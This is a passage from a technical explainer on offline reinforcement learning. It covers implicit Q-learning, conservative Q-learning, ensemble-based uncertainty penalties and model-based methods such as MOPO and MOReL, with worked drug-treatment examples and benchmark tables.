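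The critic then learns from V, and the policy copies recorded actions, giving more weight to the better ones:

L_Q = E[ (r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a))² ]

L_π = −E[ exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s))) ln π(a|s) ]

None of the losses uses an action from the learned policy, but the last step brings back a distribution constraint. An exact fit gives the same policy as a KL penalty with α = 1/β, so at β = 0.25 the policy would give drug A to only 28% of patients, even with perfect value estimates.

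IQL uses two separate networks. Q averages over outcomes, and V uses the expectile to favor the better actions. If IQL applied the expectile directly to the targets, an action that once led to a good state by luck would look like a good action. Because Q averages over outcomes, it also gives a rare loss only as much weight as its frequency in the records.

### More than imitation

A policy confined to recorded actions can only imitate single choices, but it can combine parts of different records, which researchers call stitching. Suppose one patient goes from state A to state B, receives no further treatment and dies. Another goes from state C to state B, receives vasopressin and recovers. A learner that bootstraps assigns B a high value because of the second patient, and passes that value back to A. The resulting policy leads from A through B to recovery, a path that no patient followed.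 Stitching assumes that the two patients were in the same state at B, which is doubtful if the features leave out something important.

Kostrikov and colleagues tested the idea in a U-shaped maze with one optimal trajectory (a complete recorded run) and 99 random ones. Methods that estimate the behavior policy's values and improve on them only once did badly, because the random runs made the estimated values shrink quickly with distance from the goal. IQL's values closely matched the correct ones.

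Their D4RL results show when stitching matters. These are averages over the tasks in each group, calculated from the scores that Kostrikov and colleagues report:

| Dataset | Cloning | Cloning the best 10% of runs | TD3+BC | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots, partly trained policy | 56.9 | 58.1 | 63.8 | 64.0 |
| Robots, everything recorded while training that policy | 26.9 | 59.7 | 62.4 | 70.9 |
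| Robots, partly trained and expert policies mixed | 71.7 | 104.3 | 99.6 | 95.9 |
| Small mazes | 50.1 | 56.5 | 75.0 | 74.9 |
| Medium and large mazes | 0.0 | 5.3 | 3.5 | 57.1 |

The objection partly holds on the robot tasks. Copying the best tenth of the runs does almost as well as TD3+BC and IQL, and it does better than either on the mixed data. The data for the medium and large mazes contain few or no near-optimal runs, and there IQL scores 57.1 while imitation almost always fails. TD3+BC fails there too, so bootstrapping does not guarantee that a method will combine runs successfully.

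### Data from good and bad policies

Real datasets often mix a little good behavior with a lot of bad. Kumar and colleagues acknowledged that constraints on actions can be too conservative with such data. In *Harnessing Mixed Offline Reinforcement Learning Datasets via Trajectory Weighting*, Hong, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) measured the problem by mixing 1%, 5%, 10% or 50% expert or medium-quality data into random data. None of the algorithms TD3+BC, IQL and CQL made full use of the good runs when these were rare.

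Their remedy is to sample run i, with return Gᵢ, in proportion to exp(Gᵢ/T), where a lower T favors high returns more strongly. With this reweighting, the same algorithms performed about as well on datasets with only 5% to 10% good data as when trained entirely on expert data. Reweighting made little difference on standard D4RL datasets, because those already contain enough good runs.

This reweighting is dangerous when losses are rare and random. With returns scaled from 0 to 1 and T set to 0.1, a disastrous run with a return of 0 gets about 1/22,000 of the weight of the best run. The learner would hardly ever train on the loss, even if the action that caused it was common. Hong and colleagues assume deterministic outcomes in their theory and give a counterexample to show why. Reweighting still helped in their tests with random transitions, but those tests measured average return, which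 can hide rare losses.

Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL With Realistic Datasets*, point out that a single constraint strength has to cover situations where the recorded behavior varies by very different amounts. Nearly all drivers stop at a red light, for example, but they merge onto highways in many different ways, often badly. In the paper's maze example, the recorded behavior was consistent in narrow hallways and haphazard in wide rooms. Strongly constrained policies copied the haphazard behavior and got stuck in the rooms, while weakly constrained ones hit the hallway walls. Singh and colleagues prove that when the need to depart from the data varies a lot between states, even the best single strength may allow only limited safe improvement.

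Their method, ReDS, trains a model to find actions that are common in the data but poor, and lowers the values of those actions. This gives the policy more freedom where behavior varies. ReDS reached the goal in 80% of attempts in the example maze. On a larger maze task with uneven noise, ReDS scored 73, IQL 44 and BEAR 0, using each method's D4RL settings. BEAR's failure shows that aiming for support matching isn't enough. Singh and colleagues also found that behavior varies much more evenly in the usual D4RL maze datasets, which helps explain why single-strength constraints looked so good on them.

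### Benchmarks since D4RL

Many recent studies use the OGBench benchmark (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024), which has 85 datasets across eight types of environment and tests stitching, long tasks and random outcomes. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) uses a set of 50 OGBench tasks that it describes as common in earlier offline studies. These tasks span ten environments, five that involve moving a body around and five that involve handling objects.

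The older methods are now used mostly as baselines and components. *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls TD3+BC a de facto standard baseline and improves it by adding design choices from later work. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still uses TD3+BC to teach the basic trade-off between improving the policy and staying near the data. *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026) describes IQL's value estimates as a guide for training newer kinds of policy. Kim and Lee's *Frictional Q-Learning* builds on BCQ's generative model, training its generator to separate supported actions from unsupported ones. However, the standard algorithms in the billion-step experiments failed on the hardest task.

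*Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024) compared how different algorithms improve with more data. It found that the limit was often the step that turns values into a policy, or the policy's behavior in new states at test time. Researchers had long assumed that the main obstacle was learning accurate values. In the drug example, the step from values to policy was the problem, since IQL's weighted copying gave the best drug to only 28% of patients despite perfect values. The study recommends letting the actor follow the critic's gradient toward higher-valued actions, as TD3+BC does. *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) lists this kind of update, with a cloning penalty, as an alternative to weighted copying for IQL.

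Value learning is still a bottleneck in long tasks, as the combination-lock experiment showed. Following the critic's gradient also makes the actor rely again on value estimates for actions that are not in the data. The cloning term limits how far the policy can move from the data, but within that limit its safety depends on how accurate those estimates are.

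## Conservative Q-learning

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) corrects the value estimates rather than restricting the policy. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) adds a penalty to the critic's training that lowers the values of actions with high estimates and raises the values of recorded actions. If the penalty is strong enough, an overrated action no longer has the highest estimated value, so the policy is not trained to pick it.

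### Building the objective

In the formulas below, π_β is the behavior policy, written as μ in the previous section. Here, μ is a distribution over the actions whose values CQL pushes down.

Ordinary training minimizes the Bellman error, the squared gap between each estimate and its target:

½ E_D[ (Q(s, a) − y)² ], with y = r + γ Q(s′, a′)

E_D is the average over recorded steps, so this term does nothing to stop the critic from overrating unrecorded actions. The first form of CQL adds a term that pushes values down:

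α E_μ[ Q(s, a) ] + ½ E_D[ (Q(s, a) − y)² ]

E_μ averages over recorded states, with actions drawn from μ, and α sets the strength of the penalty. This form lowers good, well-recorded actions too, so the second form pushes the values of recorded actions back up:

α ( E_μ[ Q(s, a) ] − E_D[ Q(s, a) ] ) + ½ E_D[ (Q(s, a) − y)² ]

The two terms of the penalty cancel when μ matches the distribution of actions in the data. Kumar and colleagues prove that the term that raises Q-values must weight actions by how often they appear in the data. With any other weighting, the method could overestimate the value of some policy.

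The penalty should fall on the actions that the policy is about to exploit, which are the ones with the highest estimates. Kumar and colleagues therefore choose the μ that maximizes the average Q-value plus an entropy term, which rewards spreading probability over several actions. The solution gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), and the objective becomes

α E_D[ ln Σ exp Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a) ] + ½ E_D[ (Q(s, a) − y)² ]

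where the sum runs over all actions a′. The log-sum-exp term is a soft maximum. For two actions with values of 3 and 1 it equals 3.13, and the corresponding μ puts 88% of the downward push on the first action.

Training repeats four steps:

1. Take a batch of recorded steps and compute the ordinary targets, with a′ from the current policy.
2. Compute the log-sum-exp term at each recorded state. If actions are continuous, estimate it from ten random actions and ten of the policy's own, reweighted to correct for how they were sampled.
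3. Adjust the critic to reduce the Bellman error plus the penalty.
4. Adjust the policy toward actions with higher Q-values, with a small bonus for varied choices.

When there are only a few discrete actions, the first step can use the maximum over actions instead of the policy's choice, and the fourth step is unnecessary. Adding the penalty to a standard algorithm takes about 20 lines of code. Unlike BCQ, CQL doesn't need a model of the behavior policy.

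### What one update does

A table lets each Q-value settle independently, so the effect of the penalty has an exact formula. In a given state, an action contributes α(μ − π_β)Q + ½π_β(Q − y)² to the loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives

Q(s, a) = y − α [ μ(a|s) / π_β(a|s) − 1 ]

Suppose the clinicians chose one treatment 95% of the time and another 5% of the time, while μ puts 90% of its weight on the rare one. With α = 0.1:

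| | Common treatment | Rare treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior probability π_β | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Penalty distribution μ | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| μ/π_β − 1 | −0.895 | 17 |
| Change in value | +0.09 | −1.7 |

In the log-sum-exp form, this μ arises when the ordinary targets put the rare treatment about 4.0 points ahead. The penalty reduces this lead to 2.2 points, so the policy would still prefer the rare treatment. An α of about 0.42 would make the two treatments' values equal.

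The penalty depends on the proportion of records that contain an action, not on their number. It lowers the rare treatment's estimated value by 1.7 whether the treatment appears in 5 records out of 100 or in 50,000 out of a million. The estimate is far more certain in the second case, so CQL's standard penalty only roughly reflects epistemic uncertainty. Kumar and colleagues describe a variant that divides μ − π_β by the number of records of the action, so the penalty shrinks as data accumulate.

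### Which values have a lower bound

The first form gives a lower bound on every Q-value in the recorded states. The second form bounds only the policy's expected value in each of those states, when μ equals the policy π:

Σ π(a|s) Q̂(s, a) ≤ V^π(s)

Here Q̂ is the learned estimate and V^π(s) is the true value of following π from state s. The worked example shows why the second form guarantees only the weaker statement. If the ordinary targets are correct, the estimate for the common treatment is 0.09 too high, but the estimate for a policy that follows μ is still too low, by 0.9 × 1.7 − 0.1 × 0.09, or about 1.52. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* stresses the same distinction. The weaker bound is usually more useful because, as Levine and colleagues note, the first form tends to underestimate values excessively.

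Both bounds require that rewards be bounded and that μ include only actions the data contain in that state. In the tabular case, if the data have no record of an action in a state, no Bellman error term offsets the penalty, and the value can fall without limit. α must also be large enough to outweigh sampling error, which shrinks with the square root of the number of records. Even then, the bounds hold only with high probability. Kumar and colleagues extend the second bound to linear models and to an idealized kind of neural network, but leave a rigorous analysis of deep networks to future work.

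For the second form, the required α also grows as the policy gets closer to the behavior recorded in the data. A policy that copies the clinicians exactly gets no penalty, so no finite α can guarantee that its estimate won't be too high. If the recorded outcomes were better than usual by chance, the estimate will be too high.

The bound also requires the policy to change slowly during training. Its probabilities can change by up to 0.85 if the policy gives the rare treatment to 90% of patients, but by only about 0.03 if it gives the treatment to 10%. Kumar and colleagues therefore gave the policy a learning rate of 0.00003, a tenth of the critic's.

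They also prove that CQL is "gap-expanding", meaning that with a large enough α, it overstates how much the average value of recorded behavior exceeds the average value under μ. In the example, the penalty leaves the clinicians' average unchanged and lowers the average under μ by 1.52, so it takes a larger estimation error to reverse the ranking.

"Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning" compared the values of recorded actions with the highest value among several random actions on two Hopper datasets. The recorded actions generally had higher values under CQL, while the random ones usually did under BEAR, by a gap that grew during training. On the expert data, BEAR's policy eventually got worse despite its behavior constraint.

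### A behavior constraint in disguise

Kumar and colleagues' Theorem 3.5 shows that the policy with the highest value under CQL's second form is also the solution to

maximize J(π) − α/(1 − γ) E[ D(π, π_β) ], with D = Σ π(a|s) [ π(a|s)/π_β(a|s) − 1 ]

J(π) is the return π would get if the recorded frequencies were the true probabilities, so a rare loss missing from the records doesn't lower it. The second term penalizes distance from the behavior policy in the states that π would visit. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Shao and colleagues, 2021) points out that D is the Pearson χ² divergence, which also equals Σ (π − π_β)²/π_β.

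CQL therefore amounts to a behavior constraint, but one that treats rare actions quite differently from a KL penalty. In the earlier drug example, always giving drug C, which appears in one record in 10,000, has a KL divergence of 9.2 and a χ² divergence of 9,999. For drug A, which 5% of patients received, the figures are 3.0 and 19. These are the best policies for a single decision, with the same misleading estimate of 20 for drug C:

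| α | Drug A | Drug B | Drug C | True average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9% | 91% | 0.03% | 2.7 |
| 1 | 24% | 76% | 0.1% | 3.9 |
| 0.2 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.4% | 10.0 |
| 0.01 | 95% | 0% | 5% | 9.5 |
| 0.001 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 5.0 |

With the χ² penalty, every α between 0.01 and 0.2 gives at least 9.5, whereas the KL penalty did little better than 6.5 at any strength. The χ² penalty works well because the bad drug happens to be much rarer than the good one. If drug C really were worth 20, the penalty would suppress it just as strongly.

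Another theorem bounds how much worse the learned policy can be than the behavior policy. The bound is a sampling-error term minus the learned policy's improvement over the behavior policy on the recorded data. The sampling-error term grows with 1/(1 − γ)², like the earlier bound on extrapolation error, and shrinks with the square root of the number of records per state.

### Scores on robots and games

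Kumar and colleagues compared CQL with BEAR, BRAC, behavior cloning and an unconstrained actor-critic method on the D4RL benchmark. On data from a single policy, CQL did about as well as the best alternative. For example, with data from a partly trained policy, CQL scored 58.0 on Hopper, compared with 47.6 for BEAR, and 79.2 on a two-legged walker, compared with 81.3 for BRAC.

CQL's gains were much larger on mixed data. When the datasets combined random and expert behavior, CQL scored 92.5, 91.1 and 110.5 on three robots, while the best alternative on each scored 53.0, 2.7 and 11.1. On the four medium and large mazes, CQL scored between 14.9 and 61.2, and all but one of the other methods' results were zero.

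CQL's results on a simulated robotic hand were less impressive. On human demonstrations of turning a pen, two variants scored 37.5 and 55.8, compared with 34.4 for cloning. On a related dataset that includes runs by a cloned policy, cloning scored 56.9 and both variants scored about 40.

The Atari experiments used small fractions of another agent's recorded play. They compared conservative Q-learning with QR-DQN and REM, two deep Q-learning methods without a conservative penalty.

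| Game | Best alternative, 1% of data | CQL, 1% | Best alternative, 10% of data | CQL, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −6.9 | 19.3 | 15.1 | 18.5 |
| Breakout | 11.0 | 61.1 | 151.2 | 269.3 |
| Q*bert | 384 | 14,012 | 8,624 | 13,856 |
| Seaquest | 673 | 779 | 3,937 | 3,674 |
| Asterix | 387 | 592 | 189 | 156 |

With 1% of the data, CQL won all five games. With 10%, it lost two of them narrowly.

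These scores don't show whether the value estimates are below the true values, so Kumar and colleagues also compared predicted values with the returns the policies earned. The table gives predicted minus true value on three Hopper datasets, so a negative number is an underestimate.

| Data | CQL | CQL, first form | Lower of 2 networks | Lowest of 20 networks | BEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly trained policy | −7.48 | −156.70 | 26 trillion | 885,000 | 4.32 |
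| Several policies mixed | −10.93 | −22.87 | 15 million | 2,470 | 1,399 |
| Partly trained and expert policies | −43.20 | −151.36 | 3.7 million | 24,050 | 65.93 |

Taking the lowest of several estimates, a common defense against overestimation, failed badly here without a further penalty. BEAR came closest to the true value on the first dataset, though its estimate was slightly too high. CQL's estimates were too low on all three datasets, but by much less than those of the first form. Each figure is an average over states, so the test can't rule out overestimates in particular states.

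The first form also produced worse policies. Without the term that raises value estimates for recorded actions, the average return on data from the partly trained policy fell from 1,866 to 1,028.

### Too much pessimism

CQL does harm when it lowers the estimated value of a good but uncommon action below that of a mediocre common one, as with drug A at α = 5. If it lowered every action's value in a state by the same amount, the policy would make the same choice. The penalties also accumulate over time. If a policy incurred the penalty of 1.52 from the worked example at every step, its estimated value would be about 152 too low at γ = 0.99.

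*Strategically Conservative Q-Learning* (2024) attributes CQL's overly cautious policies to excessive penalties on values both inside and outside the dataset. Zhang and colleagues tested how the mix of data affects CQL, using two simulated robots and a million recorded steps per dataset. CQL's performance fell as they replaced expert behavior with random behavior, raising the random share from 50% to 90%. Expert actions become rare in such data, and CQL penalizes rare actions.

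Kumar and colleagues adjusted α automatically, using a threshold τ for the gap between the soft maximum and the recorded actions' average value. α rises when the gap exceeds τ and falls toward zero when it doesn't. In one medium-sized maze, this raised the success rate to 53%, from 21% with α fixed at 5.

The user still has to pick the threshold τ. A threshold of 2 sometimes drove α into the millions and Q-values to around minus one million. On data from human demonstrations, a threshold of 10 was sometimes too loose, and Q-values diverged upward past a million. Kumar and colleagues chose thresholds by looking at the predicted Q-values, without running the policies.

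### Tuning without trials

*A Workflow for Offline Model-Free Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Singh et al., 2021) developed this idea into a set of rules based mainly on how the Q-values change during training rather than on their level.

If the average Q-value of recorded actions rises and then falls, the penalty has begun to dominate and the policy is probably moving toward imitating the data. The workflow recommends using the policy from around the peak and limiting the critic's capacity, for example with dropout. If the decline persists, α is probably too large.

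If the values don't fall but the Bellman error or the penalty stays high, the network may be too small. In one simulated task with a horizon of 30 steps, Bellman errors of 1 to 2 implied value errors of 30 to 60, although no two policies could differ in value by more than 30. The workflow's first remedy is a larger network. If that doesn't bring the penalty down, α is too small, and the next step is to raise it until the final penalty is below zero.

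The researchers tried these rules on real robots. A Sawyer arm trained with standard CQL failed all 12 attempts at putting a lid on a pot and all 12 at opening a drawer. The signs suggested that the network was too small, and a larger policy network succeeded 9 times with the lid and 8 times with the drawer. On another arm, the policy from just after the peak succeeded in 7 of 9 trials, while later ones succeeded in 2 to 4.

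These robot tests had few trials and kept α at 1 throughout, so they offer little guidance on choosing it. In *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Oh (2026) found that CQL's scores on the simulated walker were highly sensitive to α. Other settings also matter. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) improved CQL significantly by sampling 50 actions instead of 10 for the penalty and changing the policy's learning rate and the network's activation function.

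### Milder penalties and calibrated values

Zhang and colleagues' correction strengthens the upward push on recorded actions, so that a policy can depart from the data by a set amount before its expected value falls. In the worked example, the policy's divergence is 15.2, so with an allowance of 5, only 10.2 would count, and the underestimate would shrink from 1.52 to 1.02. But within the allowance, the penalty no longer offsets sampling error, so the estimate is no longer guaranteed to be low.

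Very low values also cause a problem when a policy trained offline continues learning from new trials. Suppose the policy's usual action is worth 10 but CQL values it at 1. A poor action that returns 3 then looks like an improvement, and the policy switches to it. Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023), in *Cal-QL*, observed this in a robot pick-and-place task. CQL's success rate dropped when the trials began and recovered as its Q-values rose to the correct range.

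Their remedy replaces Q(s, a) in the downward push with

max( Q(s, a), V_β(s) )

V_β(s) is the value of the behavior policy, estimated from recorded returns. Once an action's value falls below V_β(s), the maximum of the two no longer depends on the action's value, so the penalty stops lowering it. The resulting values are called calibrated if the learned policy's estimated value is at least V_β(s) in every recorded state.

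Across 11 tasks, Cal-QL's average score rose from 44 before the new trials to 90 afterwards, while CQL's rose from 42 to 71. The starting scores are nearly equal, so calibration mainly helps with later learning and is of little use to a hospital that can't experiment. The benefit was largest with narrow datasets. In a test with diverse data, CQL's values were already high enough, and the two methods performed alike.

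Kim and Oh address excessive pessimism during offline training itself. Their method, CPQL, blends the usual target with rewards from up to five consecutive recorded steps. This moves the estimates toward the value of a mixture of the learned policy and the behavior policy, so a smaller α is enough. The averages below come from their D4RL results:

| Method | Robots (15 datasets) | Robotic hand (8) | Mazes (6) |
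|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 49.6 | 11.7 | 20.0 |
| CQL | 67.3 | 11.7 | 50.6 |
| IQL | 68.9 | 14.8 | 63.0 |
| MCQ, a mildly conservative variant | 79.2 | 15.5 | 46.4 |
| EPQ, which penalizes only states with poor action coverage | 79.6 | 16.1 | 54.4 |
| CPQL | 83.5 | 20.8 | 66.3 |

All three milder methods clearly beat CQL on the robots, which suggests that much of its pessimism there was unnecessary. MCQ did slightly worse than CQL in the mazes. Kim and Oh acknowledge that CPQL's longer targets can hurt performance on low-quality data, the usual drawback of multi-step updates.

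### Recent uses

Newer systems still use CQL as a component. *ANCHOR* (2026) builds on it for policies that start offline and continue learning online. *XAI-Guided Conservative Decentralized Execution for Offline Multi-Agent Network Slicing* (2026) applies CQL to several agents that share a communications network.

*Offline RL for Adaptive Policy Retrieval in Prior Authorization* (2026) uses CQL to train a program that retrieves insurance rules for deciding whether to approve a treatment. The dataset covers only a small part of the possible states.

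*Offline Reinforcement-Learning-Based Power Control for Application-Agnostic Energy Efficiency* (2026) describes a CQL controller for computer power use. Its developers made sure the dataset included every action at least once across different applications and hardware. This partly meets the support condition, but the theory requires coverage of the actions in each state.

Random data can also help, unlike in Zhang and colleagues' robot tests. Van Remmerden, Bukhsh and Zhang (2025), in *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality*, trained a scheduler that assigns factory operations to machines. Its critic estimates a distribution of returns, but they apply the CQL penalty to the mean because their objective ignores risk. Training on randomly built schedules produced better policies than training on schedules from stronger methods such as genetic algorithms. They attribute this to the random data's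 broader coverage and to two features of scheduling. Every step earns a reward that directly reflects the added completion time, and a bad schedule takes as many decisions to build as a good one, so random behavior doesn't end a run early the way it does when a robot falls over.

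## Penalties from ensembles and learned models

Conservative Q-learning penalizes an action for making up a small share of the records, even if that share amounts to thousands of cases. A more direct approach is to estimate each value's uncertainty and subtract a margin that shrinks as data accumulate. Most methods do this with an **ensemble**, a group of networks trained on the same task from different random starting weights. As with BCQ's two critics, the networks' estimates tend to differ where data are scarce, because the starting weights affect them more there. The spread of these estimates is therefore a rough measure of epistemic uncertainty.

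### Subtracting disagreement

Suppose four networks value a familiar treatment at 5.9, 6.0, 6.0 and 6.1, and an unfamiliar one at 4, 7, 9 and 12.

| Rule | Familiar treatment | Unfamiliar treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Average minus one standard deviation | 5.9 | 5.1 |
| Lowest estimate | 5.9 | 4.0 |

A learner that goes by the average picks the unfamiliar treatment, while both pessimistic rules favor the familiar one.

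An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, tested the lowest-estimate rule on its own. Their method, SAC-N, is soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm with a bonus for varied actions, run with N critics instead of two. Every critic moves toward the same target:

r + γ [ min Qⱼ(s′, a′) − β ln π(a′|s′) ], with the minimum over all N critics

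The actor maximizes min Qⱼ(s, a) − β ln π(a|s), where β sets the size of the bonus. If the estimates follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, the lowest of N is on average about

m − Φ⁻¹[ (N − π/8) / (N − π/4 + 1) ] σ

Here π is the constant 3.14..., and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The multiplier of σ is about 0.6 for 2 networks, 1.6 for 10, 2.5 for 100 and 3.0 for 500. Adding networks makes the method more pessimistic, but each additional network adds less.

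In the CQL experiments, the lowest of 20 estimates was still far too high on Hopper. An and colleagues found that SAC-N needs 200 to 500 networks there. With 500, it scored 100.3 on data from a partly trained policy, compared with 0.8 for ordinary SAC and 61.9 for their own run of CQL. Across 18 robot datasets, SAC-N averaged 84.5 and CQL 73.7.

Pessimistic bootstrapping (PBRL) subtracts the standard deviation explicitly. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give each network k its own target for recorded actions:

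r + γ [ Qₖ(s′, a′) − β_in U(s′, a′) ]

U is the standard deviation across the ensemble. They found that this alone doesn't control the values of unrecorded actions, so PBRL also samples actions from the current policy in recorded states and gives them the target

max[ 0, Qₖ(s, a) − β_ood U(s, a) ]

For the unfamiliar treatment above, U is 2.9. If β_ood is 1, the four estimates move toward 1.1, 4.1, 6.1 and 9.1. Bai and colleagues start with a large β_ood and reduce it during training, as the estimates of value and uncertainty improve.

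### When networks agree on a wrong answer

Disagreement tracks error only if the networks can give different estimates where the data don't determine the value. Suppose two networks correctly value a recorded dose of 0 at 6, and both estimates rise by 2 per unit of dose. Both then value an unrecorded dose of 1 at 8, so their disagreement is zero even if the true value is 3. If one estimate instead fell by 2 per unit, the networks would value the new dose at 8 and 4, and the lowest-estimate rule would use 4.

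An and colleagues traced SAC-N's need for so many networks to this problem. It performed worse when the critics' gradients, the directions in which a change of action raises the estimate fastest, pointed the same way. Their improved method, EDAC (ensemble-diversified actor-critic), adds a penalty to the critics' training:

η / (N − 1) × Σ cos(∇Qᵢ, ∇Qⱼ), summed over pairs of different critics at recorded actions

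EDAC matched SAC-N's average score, with 85.2, and needed fewer than 50 networks on Hopper. Diversity mattered most on a small dataset of 25 human demonstrations with a robotic hand and a pen. SAC-N scored 9.5 there, cloning 25.8 and EDAC 52.1. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes that SAC-N often needs a large ensemble to perform stably.

Diverse networks still learn from the same records, so if all five recorded uses of a treatment happened to end in recovery, every network will learn that the treatment always works. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) argue in *Why So Pessimistic?* that an ensemble trained only on expert behavior also can't evaluate bad actions accurately, because it has no examples of them. For such narrow data, they add a penalty like CQL's.

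They also identify a flaw in letting all the networks learn from one pessimistic target, as SAC-N and EDAC do. Let e be a network's deviation from the ensemble average before bootstrapping, and let B be the matrix of weights with which bootstrapping adds up deviations over later steps. The amount subtracted from the average is then

independent targets: √E[ (B e)² ]

shared targets: B √E[ e² ]

Some weights in B can be negative, because training that raises a network's output for one state-action pair can lower it for another. Suppose two deviations have typical sizes of 1 and 3 and weights of 1 and −0.5. With shared targets, the penalty is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and subtracting it *raises* the estimate by 0.5. With independent targets and uncorrelated deviations, the penalty is √(1² + 1.5²), or about 1.8, and it can't be negative because the terms are squared before they are added.

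The proof assumes infinitely wide networks and the average-minus-deviation rule. Ghasemipour and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations with linear models and discarded those liable to diverge. In 221 of the remaining simulations, the penalty for at least one state-action pair turned into a bonus.

Their own method, MSG (model standard-deviation gradients), trains each network on its own estimates and subtracts four or eight standard deviations only when it updates the policy. These are its results on the medium and large mazes, with two datasets for each size:

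| Maze data | CQL | IQL | MSG, 4 networks | MSG, 64 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, "play" | 61.2 | 71.2 | 83.0 | 89.6 |
| Medium, "diverse" | 53.7 | 70.0 | 83.0 | 88.6 |
| Large, "play" | 15.8 | 39.6 | 46.8 | 72.6 |
| Large, "diverse" | 14.9 | 47.5 | 58.2 | 71.4 |

Versions with shared targets failed completely on the mazes with either 4 or 64 networks, although their code differed by only two lines.

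The robot results are harder to reconcile. A shared lowest-estimate target did as well as MSG with 4 networks. It did much worse on 7 of 12 datasets with 64, while MSG's scores barely changed. SAC-N also uses a shared lowest-estimate target, yet it improved on Hopper as An and colleagues added networks. The proof doesn't cover lowest-estimate targets, so it can't resolve this conflict.

Using independent networks slows training. MSG with 64 of them trained at about a ninth of the speed of a single network. An ensemble whose members share all but their last layer ran at 88% of the single network's speed, but it and two other efficient designs failed on the mazes with most settings.

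### Penalizing a learned simulator

A **dynamics model** is a network that predicts the next state, and often the reward, from the current state and action. It lets the learner practice on simulated experience, but the policy can exploit the simulator's mistakes just as it exploits overestimated Q-values. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, which stands for model-based offline policy optimization, subtract a penalty from every simulated reward:

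r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ u(s, a)

The method has four steps:

1. Train an ensemble of dynamics models on the recorded data.
2. Start from a recorded state and simulate a few steps with the current policy.
3. Subtract the penalty from each simulated reward.
4. Train an actor-critic algorithm on a mixture of recorded and simulated steps.

Yu and colleagues prove that a policy's return in the penalized simulator never exceeds its true return if u is at least as large as the model's error everywhere and λ = γ r_max/(1 − γ), where r_max is the largest possible reward. With γ at 0.99 and r_max at 1, λ is 99, so a model error of 0.01 costs 0.99, almost the whole of the largest reward. They also bound the true return J of the policy π̂ that MOPO learns:

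J(π̂) ≥ J(π) − 2λ E_π[ u(s, a) ], for every policy π

Here, E_π is the discounted sum of u over the steps that π takes in the model. The learned policy therefore does nearly as well as any policy that stays where the model is accurate.

Nobody knows the model's true error, so in practice MOPO sets u to the largest standard deviation that any model in the ensemble predicts for the outcome, and the user tunes λ. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this version has no guarantee. It also measures something other than disagreement. Suppose four models predict blood pressure after a drug:

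| Drug | Predicted averages | Standard deviation each model predicts | MOPO's u | Largest disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, with a variable response | 75, 75, 75, 75 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar | 60, 60, 90, 90 | 2 | 2 | 30 |

MOPO would penalize the familiar drug more, because u reflects randomness the models learned from the records. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts MOPO for real robots by penalizing epistemic uncertainty instead.

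Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, use the largest disagreement between the models' average predictions fᵢ:

disc(s, a) = max over i and j of ‖fᵢ(s, a) − fⱼ(s, a)‖

If this exceeds a threshold, the simulator moves to an artificial state called HALT, where it stays and gives a reward of −κ at every step. With a threshold of 10, only the unfamiliar drug would lead to HALT. With κ at 1 and γ at 0.99, HALT has a value of −100.

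Even with unlimited data, MOReL can fall short of the best policy by up to

2 r_max/(1 − γ) × E[ γ^T ]

where T is the time at which the best policy first takes an action that the detector flags as unknown. With the same numbers, the bound is about 181 if that happens after 10 steps, out of a possible range of 200, and 9.8 if it happens after 300.

Yu and colleagues argue that a gradual penalty has an advantage over a halt because it lets the policy take a few risky steps and return to familiar states. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the halt but gives it a reward of zero. This discourages unfamiliar actions only if continuing would be worth more than zero.

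Kidambi and colleagues report an average score of 64.4 for MOReL on 12 D4RL datasets, compared with 54.9 for CQL and 36.6 for MOPO. Without the HALT state, their simulator-trained policies often did well at first but deteriorated after a few hundred updates. But *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that MOReL's released code has no HALT state and uses a noticeably different penalty from the paper, so the scores are weak evidence for the published design.

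MOPO did best when the data were varied or the task was new. Yu and colleagues took recordings of a simulated cheetah learning to run and changed the rewards to favor jumping. MOPO's return was 4,017, compared with 1,809 for the best recorded run and 2,971 without the penalty. But on Hopper data from expert and partly trained policies, MOPO scored 23.7, compared with 56.0 without the penalty and 111.9 for behavior cloning. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026), which applies MOPO to drug dosing, also notes that MOPO often fails to recover expert-level performance from data that contain it.

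### An adversarial simulator

RAMBO trains the simulator to work against the policy. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, express this kind of pessimism as

maximize over π the minimum of J(π, m), over models m with E_D[ D(m, m_D) ] ≤ ε

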